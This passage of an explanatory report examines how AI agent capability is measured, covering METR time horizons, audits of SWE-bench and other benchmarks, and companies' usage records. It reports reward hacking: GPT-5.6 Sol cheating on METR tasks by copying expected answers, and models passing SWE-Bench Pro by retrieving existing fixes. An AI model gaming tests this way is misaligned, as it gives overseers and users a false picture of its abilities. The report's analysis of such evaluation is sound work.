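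The horizon depends on what METR does with those runs. Imagine that an agent makes six runs at a 20-hour task: one honest success, one honest failure and four cheats. If the cheats count as failures, it succeeded in one run out of six. If they count as successes, it succeeded in five out of six, and if METR discards them, in one out of two. For GPT-5.6 Sol the three methods gave these results:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
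|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. With the cheating runs excluded, METR had no data for several of the long tasks that would have shown the most about the model's limits. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

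For a user who wants work done, 11.3 hours is the most relevant figure, since a program that copies the expected answer is no use to someone who doesn't already have the answer. It may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. It may overstate that ability if some cheats escaped detection and counted as successes. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and the instructions in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in other settings. The 270-hour figure mixes skill at the tasks with skill at defeating the scoring, so it is a poor measure of either.

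METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but because the judgment partly assumes the trend, GPT-5.6 Sol can't also be used as evidence that the trend continued. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

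### How fast the horizon grows

The long-term growth is better established than any single recent figure. METR's first chart, in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. The calculations of January 2026 gave the same rate for the whole period and faster rates for its later years:

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth over one year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
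| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Many errors in the level of the horizon don't affect its growth rate. Witkin complains that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, drawn from its own circles. If those people took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be double its correct length, but the doubling time would be the same. An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious, because it would inflate the newest models' horizons more than older models'. This could well happen when the times for most of the longest tasks are only estimates.

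The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. From 2023 on, the horizon doubled every 165 days on the old set of tasks and every 131 days on the new one. The two calculations used slightly different lists of models, but METR thinks the trends differ probably because the new tasks come from a somewhat different range of difficulty. The doubling time of 89 days since 2024 is based on even fewer models. If that rate continued for two years, the horizon would grow about 300-fold, compared with 13-fold at the rate since 2019.

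Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* provides independent evidence that progress has sped up, at least in some fields. It found faster improvement on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in those fields, which makes it easier to train models on them. Epoch AI warns that harder-to-check work may not have improved at the same pace. METR's time horizon can't show whether it has, because a program scores every task in the January 2026 set.

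### The update of November 2026

METR published newer results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which examined public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research. In the rest of the title, the researchers warn that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, they added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set.

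The time horizon kept growing on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year. This doubling time is longer than the 89-day estimate but much shorter than the original seven months.

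If the "working week" means a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, and the curve has the average slope of 0.6 that METR found in 2025, then the 80 per cent horizon is about 8 hours. The model would have a 96 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and an 82 per cent chance of completing five in a row. These results would be clearly better than those in the worked example for Mythos Preview. But the slope is an assumption and the "working week" is a third-hand press figure, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

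Models did less well on the new tasks that require judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models may still be improving at this kind of work. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" in designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But Faisal's article reports that no model clears the bar on judgement-heavy work. The two accounts may both be correct if a design can be acceptable on METR's scale without being one its staff would use. In that case, models have improved, but not yet enough to save METR's researchers any work.

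The result resembles that of the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents carried out experiments competently but chose poor ones. It also fits OpenAI's account of its own research, where agents do worse than on METR's original tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46 per cent success rate for agents on two-to-four-hour tasks in October. Naam uses such company data to argue that the METR chart greatly exaggerates what agents can do in practice.

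A time horizon for judgement would be much harder to build. A program can score thousands of attempted code repairs overnight, but an expert has to read every proposed evaluation, and experts disagree. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

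## Explaining why benchmark scores and users' experience disagree

Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 per cent on GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI built from 44 occupations. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the same model scored 6.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects. A user who had tried the model could have cited one of these scores to support almost any impression of it.

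Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can simultaneously overstate and understate what agents do in practice, because a score depends on the test environment as well as the agent's ability. The best-documented example is SWE-bench, the programming benchmark used in METR's study of maintainers.

### Two audits of SWE-bench

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had created in 2024 by removing faulty problems from an older set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent).

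In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests accepted only solutions written in one particular way. In another 18.8 per cent, they checked for things the description didn't mention. For example, one problem came from a change that fixed three faults in a function of the mathematics library SymPy. The description covered only one of them but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the fault described and still failed.

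Flaws like these make scores too low. If all 82 problems were impossible, no model could score above 83.6 per cent, and the leading score was already 80.9. But the models' training data also included some of the answers, which makes scores too high. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact repair for a problem in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced repairs to other problems in similar detail. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description left out, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had information about the setting from Django's release notes.

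OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but withdrew that advice too five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. AI agents supervised by humans judged 200 of the tasks broken. In a separate review, engineers checked the suspicious tasks, with five engineers assigned to each, and judged 249 broken.

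The engineers thought that about 9 per cent of all the tasks had tests lenient enough for incomplete work to pass. That leaves about 25 per cent with other flaws, most of which cause correct work to fail. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, found a similar share, with 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. If a quarter of the tasks were unsolvable, no model could have scored above 75 per cent. The best score was 80.3 per cent, so either the engineers wrongly called some tasks broken, or models met requirements they hadn't been told about, which they could have guessed, remembered or looked up.

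Models can pass some benchmark tasks by looking up the answers. In a Cursor study reported by the software vendor Hyrax (2026), 63 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro came from finding the existing fix, either in the project's saved history or on the web. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14 under these restrictions, so it could apparently have passed most of those tasks anyway. Cursor sells a competing model, though that model's score fell by a similar amount. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because of such copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

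### Other reasons a score can be too high

Kapoor and colleagues point out that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on, and that the evaluation platform Harbor is also a training platform. A model may therefore improve much more on these tasks than on the vaguer ones users give it.

It is hard to measure how much training on similar tasks raises benchmark scores. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 in Codex on 105 new tasks that an agent can do from a command line, taken from professionals' past projects. The agent passed 23.3 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent on Terminal-Bench, an established benchmark of command-line tasks. The new tasks are also longer and harder, so training on similar tasks explains at most part of the gap.

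Benchmarks also remove obstacles that users face. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark, and finds their tasks well defined and fairly self-contained. It concludes that even high scores wouldn't mean that agents could do whole jobs.

GDPx, a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, restores one of these obstacles. In its finance tasks, the agent has to find the information it needs among thousands of files. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that only one model scored above zero in finance. The low scores are due partly to the search and partly to the grading, which gives no credit for partial success.

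### Other reasons a score can be too low

A benchmark with hundreds of tasks would be too expensive to run if each task cost $20,000, as Carlini's compiler did. In Agents' Last Exam, a run by a leading agent costs $3 to $10 on average and has to end within five hours. Only 3.8 per cent of runs reached the time limit, so even if all of those would otherwise have succeeded, the pass rate would have risen by less than four points. Sun and colleagues also found that agents that used more time and money didn't reliably do better. A small budget probably matters more for projects like Carlini's, in which agents can keep finding and fixing faults for weeks.

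Testers who prevent cheating may also take away legitimate help. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set-up without network access, where the agent can't look up the answer or the documentation that a programmer would check many times a day. Some of the 14-point drop in Opus 4.8's score in Cursor's study may therefore come from losing help that a user's agent would have had.

Safety filters, which stop a model from answering requests that look dangerous, lower some scores on GDPx because they sometimes intervene in its cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks. GPT-6 Astra was third at the launch but ranks first when these three fields are excluded. The lower score is the right one for a security researcher, whose requests trigger the same filters, but it is misleading for an accountant.

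Finally, during a benchmark nobody helps the agent past small obstacles such as the login dialog that a person handled in the CRUX team's test. The gap between full and partial success gives some idea of how much a little help might add. On the November leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, fully completed 45.9 per cent of the tasks, but its average score with partial credit was 77.4 per cent. A user who can supply a missing piece may benefit from many of the tasks counted as failures. But that piece may be the hardest part of the job, so the partial-credit score doesn't measure how much time the user saves.

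### Three benchmarks built from professional work

GDPx, Agents' Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index all try to measure work that people pay for.

| | GDPx | Agents' Last Exam | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 206, by 14 start-ups | 122 public tasks in the current version, from experts' own finished projects | 240, from freelancers' paid projects |
| Grading | All-or-nothing by default in law and finance | Mostly scripts that compare the result with a hidden reference | People compare the result with a professional's work |
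| Does partial work count? | Not in law and finance | In the average score, but not in the pass rate | No |
| Time | The agent has up to 8 hours | The agent has up to 5 hours | The professionals took about 25 hours on average |
| Best score at launch | 12% (November 2026) | 24% (June 2026) | 2.5% (October 2025) |
| Later best score | 19.3% (late November 2026) | 45.9% (November 2026) | 16.1% (July 2026) |

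For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose the 11 fields in which they expect expensive models to earn back their cost, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. They left out government, insurance and real estate. They made the tasks hard so that the benchmark could still distinguish between future models. Claude Opus 5.5 led at the launch. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra with 19.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4 per cent, overtook it within four weeks. SemiAnalysis sells a newsletter with such rankings. The start-ups that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI companies, so a test that the best models fail also advertises their product.

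Researchers led from the University of California, Berkeley, built Agents' Last Exam. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, one of them says they wanted to check predictions that agents would soon outperform people in almost all jobs. More than 250 experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. Many tasks have a condition that the agent must meet before anything else counts. For example, a program for a cutting machine scores zero if the tool would collide with something.

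The best score has almost doubled since June, but partly because the tasks were revised. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2 per cent on the original version and 42.6 per cent on the new one, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.2 and 43.4. The improvement between models is clearer on the original version, where the best score rose from GPT-5.5's 24.0 per cent to Opus 5.5's 38.2. Snorkel AI helped fund the benchmark and also sells training data.

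The projects in the Remote Labor Index range from architecture and 3D design to audio, video and web apps. They represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, and were worth $144,000, or about $600 each. A project counts as automated only if evaluators rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 per cent, about twice the score of Opus 4.8. The newer models also ran in stronger scaffolds, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, so the rise isn't due to the models alone. The center, a non-profit, developed the index with Scale, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers.

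### How one model can score above 90 per cent and below 10

GPT-5.5's results on seven tests cover almost the whole range of possible scores:

| Test | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer difficult science questions | 93.6% |
| GDPval | Produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation that experts compare with a professional's | 84.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete technical tasks from a command line | 82.7% |
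| SWE-Bench Pro | Change a program so that it passes hidden tests | 58.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete an expert's past project without any fault that the grading detects | 24.0% |
| GDPval+ | Meet every requirement on an expert's list | 22% |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete a freelance project as well as a professional | 6.3% |

Task length accounts for some of this. A science question takes minutes, while the freelance projects took professionals an average of 25 hours. METR's time horizon is based on the finding that agents fail more often as tasks get longer.

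All-or-nothing grading matters at least as much. Snorkel AI's *Grok 4.5 testing results* describes GDPval+, which covers the same sort of office work as GDPval but with different tasks. The main difference is that an answer passes only if it meets every requirement on the list. An agent that meets each of 20 requirements 93 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will meet all 20 only 23 per cent of the time. Both figures can describe the same work, which a client might call nearly finished or unusable.

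The gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index probably has more to do with the kind of work than with grading, since in both, people compare the agent's work with a professional's. GDPval's tasks mostly involve office documents, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects involve 3D models, animation or sound. Kapoor and colleagues note that the tasks agents can manage by looking at a screen are 10 to 100 times shorter than those they can manage in text.

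Missing context also lowers scores. Sun and colleagues found that about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. The agent often lacked specialist knowledge, so it wrote a makeshift script where an expert would have used the proper software. A user who explains how people in the field do the job might prevent some of these failures.

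Safety filters have little effect on most of these tests, but they can matter a lot on GDPx, as GPT-6 Astra's change of rank showed.

The people who build a benchmark decide how hard it is. *Introducing FrontierCode*, by Cognition, the company that makes Devin, gives three scores for Claude Opus 4.8 on the same coding benchmark, any of which could appear in a headline: 13.4 per cent on the hardest tasks, 34.3 on a larger selection and 51.8 on the largest. SemiAnalysis didn't draw the tasks in GDPx at random from the work done in law or chip design, so a score of 12 per cent doesn't mean that agents can do 12 per cent of that work.

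### Informal experiments and benchmarks side by side

| | Informal experiment | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | High if the user needs the result, with real accounts, vague wishes and interruptions | Lower, since the instructions are usually complete and the environment is closed |
| Sample size | One or a few tasks | Often 100 to 500 |
| Repeatability | Poor, because websites and the user's requests change | Good while the tasks and software stay the same |
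| Comparability between models | Poor, because luck can outweigh the difference between models | Good if scaffold, settings and task version match |
| Cost | From a few dollars to tens of thousands for one task, plus the user's time | A few dollars to about $50 per task, multiplied by the number of tasks |
| Openness to selection | High, because people rarely publish dull or failed runs | Lower, but companies choose which results to announce |

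When GDPx launched, Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $51.41 per task, or about $10,600 for one pass through all 206 tasks.

Benchmark scores are comparable only if the models were tested under the same conditions, and often they weren't. In Agents' Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2 per cent of the tasks when run in Claude Code and 20.4 per cent when run in Cursor. But Sun and colleagues found that among good scaffolds (the software that runs the model as an agent), the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice of scaffold. Small gaps between models mean little even when the conditions match, and only four tasks separate the first and fourth models on the current leaderboard.

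A company can also test its model honestly and then choose which results to publicize. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that OpenAI announced a 5.5-point lead for GPT-6.2 Astra over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. OpenAI compared average scores, which include partial credit, rather than the share of tasks each model completed. Astra's average also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model. None of this makes the comparison false, but a reader who wants to hand over whole jobs needs to know the share of tasks completed.

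### What to do when they disagree

If the benchmark score is high and users are disappointed, the first step is to rule out a trivial cause, such as users having a weaker model or a different scaffold than the one tested. If there is no such cause, the score is reliable only for tasks as clear and as easy to check as those in the benchmark, and users' reports are the better evidence about their own work.

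A disappointed user can then look for the reason by rewriting one failed job as a benchmark task, with all the necessary files, a full description and an exact success condition, and running it a few times. If the agent now succeeds, it probably lacked context before, and better instructions will help with similar jobs. If it still fails, the benchmark may not cover this kind of work, or leaked answers may have raised the agent's benchmark score. Some users are disappointed by work that would pass a benchmark's tests, as METR's maintainers often were.

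When the benchmark score is low but users are impressed, a checked success is evidence that the agent can do that task with the help it had. A score of 12 per cent on deliberately hard tasks doesn't count against that evidence, but a single success doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. For users who plan to correct the result themselves, the partial-credit score is closer to what they will experience than the pass rate.

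Both kinds of disagreement arose in November 2026. Kan and colleagues saw people on Twitter criticising GPT-6.2 Astra and praising Google's Gemini 4 Neon, although Astra ranked first on GDPx and Neon sixth, with 10.1 per cent. They suggest that most of these people don't have problems hard enough to show the difference, and that they judge models by how pleasant they are to work with. This is plausible, but it also conveniently defends their own benchmark. In the same article, they call Astra bad at software engineering. If many of the critics were programmers, their complaints are consistent with the GDPx result for their own field and contradict only the overall ranking.

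## Using records of real work

Companies that sell agents have records of far more runs than any tester could carry out. These records include the dull and failed sessions that people seldom post about, and most of the tasks are ones somebody wanted done. But the records reflect how much freedom people gave the agent as well as what it could do.

### How long Claude Code works without a person

Anthropic measures Claude Code's running time in turns, each lasting until the agent next stops. In the company's February 2026 study, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which had hardly changed for months. Almost all the growth was among the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from just under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026.

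Running times fell somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic notes that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and suspects that people also returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. A change in users and tasks can therefore shorten running times even if the agent stays the same. The newsletter Latent Space describes a rebound when Claude Opus 4.6 came out.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking permission in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic explains that beginners approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That seems right,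 but people who didn't trust the product probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so some of the rise in automatic approval may be because the users who stayed were more trusting to begin with.

The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In 35 per cent of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 12 per cent it needed a password or some other access. Users interrupted most often to supply technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Much of the human help was therefore information that the agent didn't have and that a benchmark task would normally include from the start.

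### Whether users hold agents back

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". It gives two main reasons. First, the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so something other than the models, such as users' growing trust, must have contributed. Second, among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

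The steady growth is weak evidence of unused ability, because better software around the model or users trying more ambitious tasks could also produce it. A 45-minute turn may also end in failure. The figures from Anthropic's staff are better evidence because they cover both how much help the model got and the results. But newer models came out during those months, and if better models needed less help, the fall in help doesn't show that the older ones could have managed with less.

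Anthropic also contrasts the longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 per cent horizon of nearly five hours. It warns that the two aren't directly comparable, since METR's figure is the time a person would need for the task. The agent's speed may explain the whole gap for the longest turns, because an agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes. Few turns are this long, but that may be because many users have small jobs.

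Agents could plausibly handle more autonomy than users give them, since many approvals are for harmless commands. But the records don't show how much more, or whether the extra freedom would lead to more finished work. To find out, someone would have to let agents run freely on a random half of similar tasks, require approval on the other half, and compare the results.

These records have other gaps. Claude classified the sessions, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying data. For agents that customers build themselves, Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls, about a million of them. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 per cent of the calls and that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It couldn't tell whether someone later checked the work, or whether a financial trade was real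 or part of a test. Many new Claude Code sessions now start without permission prompts, so a higher rate of automatic approval would no longer be good evidence of greater trust.

### Who makes the decisions

Running time shows little about how much the agent decides for itself. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines this in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or the agent. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and when the work was finished, while the agent made about 80 per cent of those about how to do it, such as which files to change.

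A typical session had about four turns, and each user message set off around ten actions, or about 16 when the agent made most of the planning decisions. Messages from users whom the model rated as novices at their task led to about five actions, and messages from those it rated as experts led to about 12. So the same product works more independently for someone who can state precisely what they want, and an experienced user's report of long unattended runs may not apply to a beginner.

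Success rates in this study depend heavily on how success is defined. Among sessions with users rated intermediate or better, 91 to 92 per cent were at least partly successful, but only 28 to 33 per cent were "verified" successes. For novices, the figures were 77 and 15 per cent. To count as verified, a session needs a favourable rating from the model that reads it and at least one concrete sign of success, such as passing tests, saved changes that match the request, or the user's confirmation that the job is done.

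A session counts as verified if the agent repairs the discount bug and all 42 tests pass, but not if it designs a new invoice layout that the shop's owner uses without comment. The 28 to 33 per cent is therefore probably too low as a success rate, while the 91 to 92 per cent includes a lot of unfinished work. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial share of use and would be the most informative about agents working alone.

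### OpenAI's research tasks

In November 2026, OpenAI published success rates for the coding agents its researchers use. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 23 per cent of the time in March and 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

The rates differ widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. In this table, the rates for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the rest come from OpenAI.

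| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

The method matters a great deal here. OpenAI described it in an earlier report in September:

1. The tasks were whatever people in the research organisation had given to agents. "Researcher" included people who build infrastructure or manage projects.
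2. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. Nobody timed a person doing them.
3. An "agentic classifier", an AI system that works as an agent itself, judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.
4. OpenAI counted human interventions separately. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one.

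The November figures use an updated version of this method, so the details may have changed. They also measure success without help, a stricter condition than success with one or two interventions.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can shift the result in either direction. Suppose 46 tasks clearly succeeded, 54 clearly failed and 50 were uncertain. The reported rate would be 46 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 31 to 64 per cent. The verdicts may also be too generous. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, researchers had to supervise agents closely because work that looked complete could contain mistakes that took a lot of effort to correct.

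The growth since March is also hard to interpret, because researchers chose which tasks to delegate and OpenAI warns that their choices changed. Suppose agents did only two kinds of work, and their success rates stayed at 79 per cent on monitoring and 25 per cent on software for running models. If monitoring grew from a quarter of the tasks to three quarters, the average success rate would rise from 39 to 66 per cent without any improvement in the agents.

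Something like this may have happened on a smaller scale. In September, OpenAI reported that agents' work on technical help and monitoring, the kinds of work they now do best, had grown especially fast since January. But it also said that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would push the average down. A doubling in seven months is large enough that better agents probably account for part of it. OpenAI could show how much by publishing the rates for each kind of work in March as well as October.

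An agent that succeeds 46 per cent of the time can still save a researcher time. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and the researcher spends 15 minutes on instructions and checking, notices every failure, and then does the failed tasks by hand. The average time per task is 0.25 + 0.54 × 3 = 1.87 hours, a saving of 38 per cent. The saving disappears if failures are hard to notice. Savings like this may help explain why 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's latest model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports, though this finding is again based on people's impressions.

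Agent activity grew much faster than the success rate. By October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, about 11 times as much as in May. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) rightly notes that running time measures activity and shows little about the quality of the results.

The same article explains why OpenAI's 46 per cent shouldn't be compared with Anthropic's announcement that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August. Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work, weighted by how long people would need to do it, and is partly based on Claude's own ratings. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. An agent's success rate on the tasks it receives doesn't show how much of the work it leads.

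### Naam's argument against the benchmarks

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), uses such company data to argue that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them are badly misleading. He estimates the task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. He gets 16 minutes from OpenAI's figures, after adjusting upward for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes from a similar chart Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

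Naam compares these with the horizons one would expect from METR's chart. METR hadn't measured the newest models on its original tasks, so he estimates their horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among the models METR had measured, the 80 per cent horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. The resulting estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times its real figure, and six hours for Google, which is 41 times its real figure. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

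If he is right, a user who reads that agents can do a day's work should expect dependable results only on jobs of about 15 minutes. That correction would be large enough to be worth checking against the published rates.

### Checking the short horizons

OpenAI's figures for the two groups of tasks are enough for a rough version of METR's curve. Treat the shorter tasks as 2.8 hours long and the longer ones as 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints. In October the odds of success were 46 to 54 and 35 to 65, whose natural logarithms are −0.16 and −0.62. The slope β is the difference, 0.46 per doubling of task length. The 50 per cent horizon is then 0.16 / 0.46 = 0.35 doublings below 2.8 hours, and the 80 per cent horizon another 1.386 / 0.46 = 3 doublings below that. The same calculation for March gives the first column:

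| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 16-minute figure agrees with Naam's, partly by luck, since he used more detailed data and adjusted them. The slow growth at the 80 per cent threshold also fits his account. But at 50 per cent, the horizon doubled about every five months, faster than METR's original estimate of seven. The same records therefore support growth much slower than forecast at 80 per cent and about as fast as on the benchmarks at 50 per cent. Both rates are uncertain because there are only two points per month and the mix of tasks changes. The 80 per cent horizons are less reliable because they are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the calculation.

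An 80 per cent horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. The model discussed earlier has a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about eight. If 15 per cent of requests fail whatever their length, because the instructions are unclear or a tool is broken, the agent must succeed on 94 per cent of the rest to succeed on 80 per cent overall. It does so only on tasks of up to about 1.6 hours. If 20 per cent of requests fail in this way, the agent cannot reach 80 per cent overall, however short the tasks are.

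Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, and he says his conclusions hold despite uncertainty about how large it should be. But changing the adjustment by even a few percentage points can greatly change the resulting number of minutes. The unadjusted figure is also useful to users, because unclear instructions and broken tools are part of real work.

The two sides also measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to the project, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) explains, and Naam accepts that an insider could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume an insider who is ten times as fast, Naam's 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold.

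The rest of the gap may well come from the tasks themselves. Epoch AI, whose classification of research work OpenAI uses, had already pointed out that METR's tasks leave out much of what makes research difficult. Coordinating five projects in a million lines of code without a clear criterion for success is very different from training a small language model. Lee adds that the goal of a real task can change while people are working on it. METR also found that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between fields, which makes a gap of this size less surprising.

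The definitions of success also differ. A program scores most of METR's tasks, while OpenAI's classifier infers what the researcher wanted and whether the agent delivered it. If an agent asks a sensible question and the researcher answers, the task may no longer count as a success without help, though most employers would accept such a question from a new colleague. It is also unclear which models produced the company figures. Researchers probably used several, including some that were never released to the public, whereas each extrapolated horizon is for a single model.

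Naam therefore has a strong case against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over to an agent. His case that the charts are wrong is weaker, because METR never presented them as a measure of work inside AI companies. He grants much of this and says he objects to how people use the charts to predict the future.

### A different reading of the same kind of data

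The main evidence on the other side is a METR assessment that appeared two weeks before Naam's article. METR spent months examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up by October 2026. Zvi takes the assessment as a sign that AI may soon be improving itself with little human involvement.

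The assessment doesn't refute Naam, because it measures progress by the kind of benchmark he distrusts. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. METR partly disagrees because it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

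Both accounts could be largely correct. Anthropic told METR that its research had sped up mainly because AI assisted people, and less because AI worked fully autonomously. As the three-hour task showed, an agent that fails more than half the time can still save a researcher a good deal of work. A company can therefore speed up its research considerably with agents that can't work unsupervised, so the speedup isn't evidence that its agents are autonomous.

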